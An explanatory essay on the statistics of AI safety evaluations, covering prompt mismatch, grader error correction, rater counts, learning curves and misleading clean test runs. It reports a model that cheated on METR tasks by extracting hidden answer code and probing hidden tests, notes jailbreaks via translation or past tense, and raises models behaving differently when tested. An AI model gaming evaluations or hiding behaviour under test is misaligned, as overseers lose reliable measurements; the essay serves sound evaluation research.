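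Suppose AI halves the time for 40% of tasks and makes no difference to the others. The average saving per task is 20%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving on the rest is 12.5%, however many tasks they submit. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the real benefit and describes the data as "only very weak evidence" about how much the speedup has grown.

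### Test prompts and real requests

Researchers usually write the prompts for safety tests rather than sampling them from real conversations, so the evaluator has to ask how closely those prompts resemble the requests that the verdict is about.

Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity measure used the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network's representation of its meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either represents real use.

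But a set of harmful requests is supposed to differ from what most people ask, and it could still closely resemble what attackers send. Kaur acknowledges this and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether it does. Kaur argues that building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, mostly short, repetitive, single requests in English. Attackers have got past models' safety training just by translating a request or putting it in the past tense. The paper recommends datasets that are both larger and more varied. Adding 5,000 short English requests would reduce random error, but it wouldn't show how a model responds in Swahili.

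An evaluator therefore can't infer anything about failures in real use from a clean result without assuming some link between the test prompts and real requests. Kaur argues that a model's failures could all lie among requests that almost never appear in the test but make up nearly all of real use. The model would then pass the test and fail almost constantly after release.

How much additional testing helps depends on how closely the test prompts match real requests. Suppose 5% of real requests are in languages that the test leaves out, and the other 95% resemble the test prompts. After 299 clean responses, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate for those 95% is 1%, but the model might fail on every request in the missing languages. The overall limit is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or just under 6%. After 29,956 clean responses, the overall limit is still just over 5%.

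Suppose instead that the test covers every kind of request, and none is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test. The failure rate in real use can then be at most ten times the rate in the test. The upper limit on the real-use rate is 10% after 299 clean responses and 1% after 2,995, so the evaluator can make up for the mismatch by using ten times as many prompts. Both calculations assume that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

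### Correcting the grader

Meng's identity describes the error caused by which items get into the sample. It assumes the recorded values are right, so it doesn't cover mistakes by the grader.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests. The grader catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The share of responses it flags will settle at

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 99.9\% = 1.09\%$$

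About 11 in 12 flags are false. If the standard is a failure rate below 1%, this model's true rate is a tenth of the limit, but false flags push its measured rate above the limit. More samples therefore make a wrong verdict more likely. An evaluator who passes models when fewer than 1% of responses are flagged will pass this one 33% of the time with 100 responses, 18% with 10,000 and almost never with a million.

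If the evaluator knows how often the grader makes each mistake, the correction is simple. Let p be the true failure rate, d the share of failures that the grader catches, and w the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The measured rate r is dp + w(1 − p). Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{r-w}{d-w}$$

In the example, (1.09% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) recovers the true rate of 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests in general.

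People have to label some responses to estimate d and w, and when failures are rare, a small error in w can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If w is 1% but the evaluator estimates it as 0.9%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the estimate is 1.2%, the corrected rate is negative.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. For n graded responses, and a human-labelled set with m₀ harmless responses and m₁ failures, it is approximately

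$$\frac{1}{(d-w)^2}\left(\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,w(1-w)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,d(1-d)}{m_1}\right)$$

Grading more responses shrinks only the first term. With 1,000 human-labelled harmless responses, the standard error in the example can't fall below about 0.35 points, more than three times the failure rate. Lowering that minimum to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 labelled harmless responses.

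At that point, the evaluator would do better without the model grader, because having people label 4,000 randomly chosen responses would give the same standard error. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected grader helps most when about half of the responses are positive, and even then only if it is accurate enough. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, beat human labels alone, though one did on an easier benchmark.

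For rare failures, it makes more sense to have people check the flags. Out of 100,000 responses in the example, the grader flags about 1,090, of which 90 are real failures. People can remove the false flags one by one instead of subtracting an estimated average number of them. The evaluator divides the 90 confirmed failures by the 90% detection rate, which gives 100 failures, or 0.1%. If 200 known failures were used to measure the detection rate, the standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, and the method takes fewer than 1,300 human checks. Grading more responses helps with this method, as long as people check the new flags. But the 200 known failures have to resemble the ones that the grader missed.

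### When the grader's error rates change

The formula works even if failures are more common in the test than in the human-labelled set, but the grader must make the same mistakes in both. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested that assumption with five attacks on four open models. A model grader called StrongREJECT picked out responses that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. They judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.

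Four other graders then judged an evenly balanced subset of these responses and did little better than chance. One was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's. This result applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most refusals are easy to recognise and never entered the sample, so the graders would do much better on a normal mixture, but the flagged responses determine the measured failure rate.

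False flags distort results even more when attackers make many attempts. Suppose a request never produces a harmful response, but the grader has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success is 63% in 100 attempts, and in 1,000 attempts it is almost certain. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false flags.

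Adding graders may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For some requests, the graders in that paper agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the graders' average accuracy to 70%, but it also removed requests that real users might send, so the test may match real use less well.

Correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can create a false difference between them. Suppose both models fail on 0.1% of requests, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of the first model's harmless responses and 1.5% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both scores using the grader's error rates on the first model, the second model appears to fail 0.66% of the time. Testing more responses would make this false difference more statistically significant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge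 Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators not to use the same correction for different models without justifying it. They should also publish the grader's error rates with intervals, the size of the human-labelled set, and which sources of randomness the final interval includes.

### How many people should label each response

These corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about what is harmful. If 60% of all possible raters would call a response harmful, most of a random panel of five will call it harmless 32% of the time. With 11 raters, this still happens 25% of the time.

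*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations based on human ratings of material such as toxic comments and chatbot conversations. The simulations varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few to compare two models reproducibly, and evaluators often needed more than ten.

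The best way to divide a fixed budget of ratings between items and raters depends on the score. Adding items helps more than adding raters if the score measures how often a model matches the majority label, but a score meant to reflect the whole range of opinion needs more raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with the right balance, while a larger budget divided badly could still give unreliable results. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that even five to ten responses per item, from each model and each team of raters, were too few for many common measures. The two studies share several researchers, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

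More raters give a better estimate of how opinion is divided, but only in the population the raters come from. Someone still has to choose a scoring rule to determine whether a response counts as a failure when 60% of people find it harmful.

### Three scores from the same runs

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended heavily on the scoring rule (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

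| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of scoring cheating attempts can bias the measurement. Counting them as failures underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, and counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them makes the remaining runs a selected sample, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

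More runs of the same tasks would give a more precise success rate for each task under a given definition of success. More long tasks would also help, since only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. But neither would reconcile the figures of 11 hours and 270 hours, because they use different definitions of success.

The evaluator could settle part of the disagreement by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, since the model would then have to solve them or fail. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. The rest of the disagreement depends on what the verdict claims. The cheating shouldn't count as success if the claim is that the model can do a week of honest engineering work, but it is direct evidence that the model can get around restrictions, if that is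 the claim being tested.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

### Finding the largest error

Before collecting more samples, the evaluator should compare the test prompts with the requests the verdict is about, including their languages, lengths and topics. This comes first because the grader's error rates depend on the responses it grades, so an audit of the grader on the wrong kind of prompts may have to be repeated. The evaluator can then have people check the grader's work separately for each model. Changing the scoring rule comes next and usually takes little effort, because the evaluator can apply the new rule to existing responses.

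These checks roughly estimate the size of each error. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 responses to English prompts and has used 1,000 human-labelled harmless responses to correct the grader from the earlier example. Suppose also that 5% of real requests are in other languages, and that counting partial help as a failure would raise the measured failure rate by half a percentage point.

| Source of error | Possible size | With 10,000 more English prompts |
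|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts and chance in responses | ±0.23 points | ±0.16 points |
| Estimate of the grader's false flags | ±0.69 points | Unchanged |
| Whether partial help counts | 0.5 points | Unchanged |
| Untested languages | Up to 5 points | Unchanged |

The evaluator should test the missing languages next. If 299 prompts in those languages produced no failures, the most those languages could add to the overall failure rate would fall from 5 percentage points to about 0.05. People should grade the responses because, as Beyer and colleagues point out, most model graders are trained and tested mainly on English.

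The grader's false flags are the next largest error, and the evaluator can remove them by checking only about 109 flagged responses. The evaluator can handle partial help by publishing the result under both rules. After that, the remaining money is best spent on sending more prompts.

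## Training an automated grader on more labelled examples

Besides correcting a verdict for the grader's mistakes, a developer can try to improve the grader itself. Many automated graders are classifiers. People label a set of responses as failures or acceptable, and a training algorithm searches for patterns that separate the two groups. Retraining such a grader on more labelled responses usually makes it more accurate, but it can also make it worse, and some mistakes remain however many examples are added.

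### The lowest error a grader can reach

A classifier's error is the share of new responses that it labels wrongly. This depends partly on which n labelled responses the developer happened to draw for training. The expected error is the average error over all the samples of size n that the developer might have drawn, and a learning curve is a graph of expected error against n.

Even the best classifier usually makes some errors. If 30% of people would call a certain response harmful, and each label comes from one randomly chosen person, any classifier will disagree with the label on such responses at least 30% of the time. Let η(x) be the probability that response x gets the label "failure". The best classifier answers "failure" whenever η(x) is above one half, and its error, called the Bayes error, is

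$$L^* = \text{average of } \min(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x))$$

A training algorithm is universally consistent if its expected error approaches the Bayes error as n grows, for every distribution of responses and labels. According to Kumari's *Topics in Random Matrices and Statistical Machine Learning* (2018), Charles Stone gave the first proof for the k-nearest-neighbour rule in 1977. This rule labels a new response by majority vote among the k labelled responses most similar to it. The proof requires k to grow without limit while k/n shrinks to zero.

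### Smart rules

Like a consistent test, a universally consistent classifier can temporarily get worse as it gets more data. In a 1996 textbook, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi called a training algorithm "smart" if its expected error never rises as labelled examples are added, whatever the distribution of the data. Common algorithms don't meet this definition. In one of the textbook's examples, copying the label of the single nearest neighbour works better with one labelled example than with two.

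A similar case is easy to build. Suppose each response has a position on a line, with similar responses close together. Harmful responses make up 10% and all sit at the centre, while harmless ones are spread evenly along the line. With one labelled example, the grader gives every response the same label, and its expected error is 18%. With two, the expected error rises to 19.1%. This is because, when the sample contains one example of each kind, the harmful example at the centre is on average the nearer neighbour for 62.5% of harmless responses, and the grader mislabels them as harmful.

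In *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, Pestov (2022) constructed an algorithm that is both universally consistent and smart. This disproved a conjecture by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, which had stood for about 25 years, that no such algorithm exists. The conjecture was plausible because a universally consistent algorithm has to keep considering more complicated classifiers as data arrive, and each added complication could increase its error.

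Pestov's algorithm divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each region the majority label of the examples in it. If the regions stay fixed, adding examples never raises the expected error. But fixed regions may be too coarse to reach the Bayes error, so the algorithm eventually has to split them, which can raise the expected error.

Suppose 1% of responses are failures, and the grader treats all inputs as one region and labels them by a majority vote of three examples. The best it can do is answer "acceptable" every time, which gives an error of 1%. Occasionally two or three of the examples are failures, so the grader labels every response a failure, and this possibility raises the expected error to 1.03%. If the grader instead splits the inputs into two halves, one with a failure rate of 2% and the other with none, and uses three examples in each, the expected error rises to 1.06%,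 even though the grader has twice as much data.

The split doesn't help here because "acceptable" is still the best answer in both halves. It does harm because the chance of a wrong vote is roughly proportional to the square of the failure rate. In the half with a 2% rate, a wrong vote is about four times as likely as before the split, but only half of the inputs are affected, so the harm doubles. With five examples in each half instead of three, the expected error would have fallen to 1.004%.

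However, a grader that never splits would do badly if the two halves had very different failure rates. With rates of 80% and 0%, a single vote of three would be wrong 47% of the time, compared with 13% for separate votes of three.

Pestov's solution is to split a region only after a separate batch of examples has shown that its labels are mixed. At each stage, the share of failures among the region's examples in that batch must lie between ε and 1 − ε, where ε starts large and shrinks toward zero. A region with 1% failures therefore normally stays whole until ε has fallen below 1%. By then, the algorithm requires so many examples that the votes in the new, smaller regions, which come from another batch, are reliable. Between stages, the algorithm keeps its old classifier and ignores new data.

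The waiting makes the algorithm very slow to learn, and Pestov says it is too slow for practical use. The theorem shows that steady improvement is possible in principle, but gives developers no reason to expect it from the software they use.

### How often real learning curves go wrong

Most training algorithms choose the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data, where loss measures how bad each prediction is. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) proved that linear models trained this way with several standard losses can get worse with more data. However large the developer's sample is, there is some distribution of data for which expected loss will still rise at a larger sample size.

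More training data can increase error even in a model with only one adjustable number. Suppose a model multiplies its input by h, and the right answer is always 1. The input is 0.1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 1 in the remaining case. Choosing h to minimise the squared error on the training data gives an expected squared error of 0.082 with one example and 0.095 with 99. The error rises because a larger sample is more likely to contain the rare input, and a single one moves h far from the value that fits all the others. As the sample grows further, the share of rare inputs approaches 1 in 1,000 and the error settles at about 0.074.

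A more familiar setback, called peaking or sample-wise double descent, occurs when a linear model has about as many training examples as features, the numbers that describe each input. With fewer examples than features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the usual method picks the set with the smallest weights. With equally many examples and features, only one set fits, and it has to reproduce every random error in the labels, often with very large weights. With many more examples, the random errors average out.

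Loog and colleagues think Robert Duin was probably the first to show peaking in an experiment, in the 1990s. Preetum Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) drew new attention to it. The table uses the standard formulas for linear regression with 100 independent, normally distributed features and label noise whose variance is a tenth of the signal's. A model that had learned nothing would score 1.

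| Training examples | Expected squared error above the minimum |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 1.1 |
| 98 | 9.8 |
| 110 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.10 |

Peaking matters for probes, which are small, often linear classifiers that take a neural network's internal activity as input. Large networks represent each input with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a human-labelled dataset can easily contain about that many examples. *Task Matrices* (2025) found peaking in linear maps between networks' internal representations. On a collection of scene photographs, classification accuracy rose with the number of images used, then dropped sharply near 768, the number of values the image model CLIP uses to represent each image. The researchers avoided the drop by using far more images.

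A remedy that needs fewer resources is regularization, which penalises large weights during training. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019), Viering, Mey and Loog tuned the penalty on separate data, and the peak in the average learning curve disappeared. According to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022), regularization can prevent peaking but needs careful tuning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, possibly because common practices such as stopping training early prevent it. Double descent therefore probably poses little risk to a developer who trains a large grader with ordinary care.

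In dipping, a grader's error falls at first and then rises for good as labelled examples are added, and regularization doesn't cure it. Suppose the failures cluster in the middle of some scale and the acceptable responses form two equal clusters on either side. A simple grader calculates the average position of each group and assigns a new response to the nearer average. In a small sample, the acceptable examples may by chance come mostly from one side. The grader then gets that side and the middle mostly right but misses the other side, so its error is a little above 25%. With unlimited data, both averages fall in the middle and the error approaches 50%. This grader is too simple to represent the right answer, so the developer should replace it with a more flexible grader instead of collecting more labels.

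The best estimate of how common such problems are comes from Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for about two dozen algorithms. The main analysis covers 72 classification datasets, with 25 repetitions at each training size. Without rescaling of the input features, 14.3% of the curves were "ill-behaved". That figure includes curves that never got worse but improved in an unexpected pattern, such as a plateau followed by a sudden gain. Error rose significantly at some point on 11.1% of the curves. Peaking appeared on 4.4% and dipping on 7.1%, though a curve counted as dipping if its final error was above an earlier low, so some of these might recover with more data.

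Yan and colleagues caution that their tests could produce up to 5% false positives in the worst case, so the peaking figure alone proves little. The differences between algorithms were large:

| Algorithm | Share of ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Small neural network | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
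| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Putting the features on a common scale largely fixed the neural network's curves but did little for most other algorithms. All the datasets were tables of numbers and categories, and the algorithms ran with default settings, so the percentages don't apply directly to a grader that reads text. But they show that setbacks occur outside specially constructed examples, and that the choice of algorithm greatly affects how often they occur.

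### Accepting only updates that pass a test

A developer can guard against setbacks from retraining by keeping the old grader until a new one proves better. Viering and colleagues built a procedure, called a wrapper, that does this with any training algorithm. Whenever a new batch of labelled examples arrives, the wrapper sets some aside and trains a new classifier on the rest and all earlier data. It then compares the two classifiers on the examples set aside and switches only if the new one is significantly better. The examples set aside join the training data for the next round.

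If each comparison has at most a 5% chance of accepting a classifier that is no better, the chance that none of n rounds makes things worse is at least 0.95ⁿ. For 40 rounds, this guarantee is only 13%, but the wrapper did much better in experiments. The table gives the average error over a series of updates, followed by the share of updates after which the error rose. The first two datasets were designed to cause peaking and dipping.

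| Method | Peaking data | Dipping data | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the new classifier | 19.8%; 31% | 49%; 50% | 42%; 27% |
| Switch only if significantly better | 20.8%; under 1% | 38%; under 1% | 41%; under 1% |
| Always use the new one, with tuned regularization | 14.7%; 43% | 49%; 50% | 35%; 45% |

On the digits, the classifier with tuned regularization got worse after nearly half of its updates but had the lowest average error, so its setbacks must have been small compared with its gains. A grader can avoid ever getting worse by ignoring every new example, so most developers would prefer the tuned classifier to one that never gets worse but makes more mistakes overall.

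The wrapper's main drawback is that it needs labelled data for each comparison. The test that Viering and colleagues used counts only examples on which the two classifiers disagree. If the new classifier is right on all m of these, the p-value is 1/2ᵐ, so it needs at least five such examples to pass at the 5% level. An old grader with a 1% error rate makes five mistakes in 500 examples on average. If only 100 examples are set aside each time, it will usually make about one mistake, and even a perfect replacement will almost never pass. The wrapper can then keep a mediocre grader indefinitely, so it is no longer consistent. Setting aside more examples each round than the last solves this, but *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that classifiers inside such a wrapper may still learn more slowly.

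*Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) describes another wrapper that, with high probability, never makes the classifier worse, and proves that the wrapped algorithm learns at essentially the same rate as the original. Neither wrapper guarantees that the expected error never rises. An accept-or-reject test can't guarantee this by itself, because it always has some chance of accepting a worse classifier. For example, if the old grader has an error of 5%, the new one has an error of 7%, and the test has a 1% chance of accepting the new one, the expected error after the test is 5.02%.

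In *Monotone Learning*, Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) get around this by deliberately making the early classifiers worse. In the example, reversing a random 0.1% of the old grader's answers would have raised its error to 5.09%. If the wrapper removes this noise at the next update, the error falls by 0.09 points, which is more than the expected loss of 0.02 points from accepting the wrong grader. Noise would improve a classifier that is wrong more than half the time, so the wrapper first compares each classifier with its exact opposite and keeps the better one. Bousquet and colleagues prove that this approach can make any training algorithm smart, including those that sort inputs into more than two classes.

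With m examples, the wrapped algorithm is guaranteed only to do about as well as the original would with some number of examples between m/30 and m, plus an extra error that shrinks as m grows. Kam (2023), in *Towards a Linear-Data Monotone Wrapper Algorithm for Machine Learning Algorithms*, calculated that the wrapper uses about 86% of the data for comparisons and other checks instead of training. In an example with three equally common classes and a starting classifier that always gives the same answer, the wrapper doesn't accept even a perfect replacement until it has at least 38,229 labelled examples. A developer with a few thousand labels would do better to tune the regularization and compare the old and new graders on fresh labelled responses. They can go back to the old grader if the new one is clearly worse.

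### Shortcuts that more examples leave in place

The discussion so far assumes that the grader will judge responses like those it was trained on. Universal consistency relies on the same assumption, because it means only that the error approaches the lowest possible for the distribution that supplied the training examples. A grader can reach that minimum and still fail on responses from a different distribution, and neural networks have a tendency that makes such failures more likely.

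When an easy feature and a difficult one both predict the label, training tends to favour the easy one, which is called simplicity bias. Training adjusts a network's weights in proportion to its remaining mistakes. Learning the easy feature soon removes most of those mistakes, which leaves little pressure to learn the difficult one. Harshay Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle both predicted the label, but the networks relied on the digit alone. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to chance, although the vehicle still predicted the label.

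Suppose a developer trains a grader on responses from a model that either refuses with an apology or gives harmful help without one. The developer wants the grader to recognise harmful help, but "no apology means failure" fits every example equally well and is easier to learn. The evaluator then tests the model with a new attack, and 20% of the harmful responses open with an apology before helping anyway. A grader that relies on the apology misses all of these. If the model's true failure rate is 1.2%, the measured rate will be 0.96%, and the model will appear to meet a standard of 1%. Grading more responses makes this false pass more certain.

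Another 100,000 examples from the original source won't fix the grader, because the shortcut gives the right label for all of them. If the developer measures error on held-out examples from the same source, the error will fall smoothly to zero, so the learning curve won't reveal the problem either.

Real training data usually contain a few exceptions to the shortcut. If one harmful response in 1,000 opens with an apology, a set of 1,000 harmful responses will contain about one exception and a set of 100,000 about 100. A network might learn the intended rule from 100 exceptions. But the shortcut is right for about 99.9% of harmful responses in both sets, so learning a harder rule improves average training performance just as little in the larger one, and a large network can memorise the exceptions instead.

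Shortcuts may be one reason the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did badly on responses to jailbreak attacks, since attacks change the wording and style of responses. But the flagged responses may have been hard to judge for other reasons, so the study doesn't show that shortcuts were the cause.

### Which new examples help

The most useful new examples are those where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In the apology example, these are harmful responses with an apology and acceptable responses without one. If the developer pays people to label another 1,000 harmful responses from the original source, about one will contain an apology. If the 1,000 come from the new attack, about 200 will.

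The developer needs both kinds. If every new example with an apology is harmful and long, while the old refusals were short, the grader can replace its first shortcut with one based on length. Such shortcuts are harder to learn from pairs of responses that differ only in whether they are harmful. For instance, a developer can take a response that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions, and write a second version with the same opening, length and tone but harmless instructions.

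Nobody can list all the shortcuts in advance, so the developer also has to search for them. One method is to train two graders on different data and have people label the responses they disagree on. This misses mistakes that both graders make, so people should also label a random sample of responses from each new attack, language and model under test. Anthropic's training against blackmail likewise generalised better when the examples were unlike the test scenarios.

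To find out whether the new examples have helped, the developer needs a test set that the grader wasn't trained on. If the retrained grader catches all of 299 independently collected harmful responses that open with an apology, its miss rate for such responses is below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer can also plot two learning curves, one for the grader's error on test examples from the original source and one for its error on examples from new sources. If the first keeps falling while the second stays flat, more labels from the original source are a waste of money.

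## Interpreting a long run of clean results

A grader that has learned a shortcut can miss every failure of a certain kind and give an unsafe model a clean result. The same can happen if the prompts never trigger the dangerous behaviour, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. After a long run of clean results, an evaluator therefore has to consider how likely the test was to reveal a danger if one existed.

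### A limit that clean trials can't pass

Suppose an evaluator considers three possibilities before testing a model:

- The model is safe and never fails (50%).
- It is unsafe and fails on 1% of test requests (45%).
- It is unsafe but never fails during the test (5%).

To update these probabilities, the evaluator multiplies each one by the chance of a clean result under that possibility, then rescales them to add up to 100%. After n clean trials,

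$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{0.45 \times 0.99^n + 0.05}{0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.99^n + 0.05}$$

The last column shows what an evaluator would calculate after ignoring the third possibility and starting from even odds.

| Clean trials | Probability that the model is unsafe | If the evaluator trusts the test completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 30% | 27% |
| 299 | 12.6% | 4.7% |
| 500 | 9.6% | 0.7% |
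| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.004% |

As clean trials accumulate, the probability that the model is unsafe falls toward 9.1% but no lower. Clean trials can eventually rule out an unsafe model that fails 1% of the time under test, but they can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one that never fails under test. The odds between those two stay at ten to one in favor of the safe model, however long the test runs.

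In this example, one unsafe model in ten would never fail the test, so clean results can raise the odds that a model is safe by at most a factor of ten. An evaluator who considers a false pass 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and starts from even odds, needs a factor of 100. No number of clean trials can provide that unless the evaluator believes that at most 1% of unsafe models would never fail.

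The 5% is only a guess, and clean results can't correct it. If the evaluator had started with 0.5% for the hidden danger and 49.5% for the visible one, the limit would have been about 1%.

The limit is permanent only if the hidden danger never shows up in the test. If a model with such a danger fails once in 10,000 test requests, the probability of "unsafe" seems stuck at 8.3% after 1,000 clean trials, but it falls to 3.5% after 10,000 and 0.5% after 30,000.

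### When clean results lower confidence

In that example, confidence in the model's safety levels off but never falls as clean results accumulate. It can fall if graders sometimes flag harmless responses by mistake. A working test would then normally produce some flags over a long run, so having none suggests that the test is faulty.

Suppose a working grader flags 1% of harmless responses, and there is a 2% chance that the test is broken and never flags anything, perhaps because a software fault discards the grader's output. The evaluator collects 500 responses and gets no flags. If all the responses are harmless, a working test would produce this result only 0.66% of the time, while a broken one always would. The probability that the test is broken is now

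$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0066} \approx 76\%$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or to fail on 1% of requests. Suppose also that a working grader catches every failure, and that the test is just as likely to be broken whether or not the model is safe.

| Responses, none flagged | Probability that the test is broken | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% |
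| 100 | 8% | 71% |
| 200 | 21% | 80% |
| 500 | 86% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

Confidence in the model peaks at around 200 responses. After 1,000, the evaluator is almost certain that the test is broken and knows no more about the model than before testing. (The 86% is higher than the 76% above because the model may now be unsafe, and a working grader would flag an unsafe model even more often.)

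A single flag among the 500 responses would have raised the probability of safety to 99%, even if nobody checked whether the flag was correct. It would show that the grader works, and a working grader should have flagged about ten responses from an unsafe model.

If a working grader never flagged harmless responses, a clean result would be unsurprising for a safe model. The probability of safety would then rise toward 98% without ever falling.

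### Pots, witnesses and prime numbers

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau et al., 2016) analyses this effect with examples from outside AI. In one, a Roman pot found in Britain is equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% for Italian clay. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

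Five positive results in a row raise the probability of British origin to 95%. The probability falls to 90% after ten in a row and to 62% after 20. An ordinary British pot should have produced some negative results by then, so an unbroken run suggests that the pot is contaminated, and the test is useless on contaminated pots.

The same model applies to police line-ups. Suppose 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. With even prior odds and error rates based on a psychology experiment, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three witnesses all pick the suspect, and falls to 52% after 13 do. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them found the defendant guilty.

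These calculations assume that a biased line-up affects every witness, that the witnesses are otherwise independent, and that a broken test gives no information about the truth. Gunn and colleagues show what happens without the last assumption. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, a long run of positive results leaves the probability of British origin at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still works slightly better than chance on contaminated pots, confidence falls at first but eventually rises toward certainty. A faulty grader that still catches some failures could produce the same pattern.

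In some cases, additional clean results barely raise confidence but don't lower it. Cryptographers check whether a large number is prime by repeating a randomised test. If the number isn't prime, each repetition has at most a one in four chance of missing this, so 64 repetitions should reduce the risk to at most one in 2¹²⁸. But a memory error could make the computer accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in ten trillion after a month without a restart. From the 21st repetition on, a memory error is the larger risk, so the remaining 43 repetitions add little. Error-correcting memory would make this risk much smaller.

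Confidence levels off in the prime test because a working test always accepts a true prime, so a long run of acceptances is expected. Confidence falls when a broken test is more likely than a working one to give the same result every time, as it is with the pots, even when the pot is British.

### How 17,921 clean tests can weaken a safety claim

Safety engineers had already studied the problem. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) considers software that has to act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. The safety claim is that the software fails on at most one demand in 1,000. In each test, an "oracle", which acts as the grader, decides whether the software responded correctly.

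In one example, an assessor starts out 99.6% confident in the claim, but that confidence falls to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a reported failure.

The assessor expects even good software to fail about once in 2,500 demands, or seven times in a test of this length. If the oracle worked, the chance of a clean result would be only about 0.7%. The clean result therefore raises the probability that the oracle is wrong from 0.6% to 47%.

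In this example, the oracle is usually wrong because the specification, the document that defines what the software should do, is wrong. A wrong oracle alone would make the tests worthless without making the software worse, but the assessor believes that software built to a wrong specification fails on about a third of demands. The clean result raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.4% to 33%, which accounts for nearly all of the lost confidence.

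If the oracle's errors did not depend on the software's quality, confidence could fall from a peak but never below its starting point. This is true of the grader in the example above, so the probability of safety falls back to 50% but no lower.

Littlewood and Wright also assume that the tests are independent and match real use, that a correct oracle reports every failure, and that a wrong one reports none. They call the last assumption conservative and say it probably strengthens the effect. They found the example by computer search and don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs. With less extreme numbers, confidence rose with testing, then fell only very slightly in very long tests.

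The effect disappears if the claim is that the software never fails. A perfect system always gives a clean result, so

$$P(\text{perfect} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{P(\text{perfect})}{P(\text{clean})}$$

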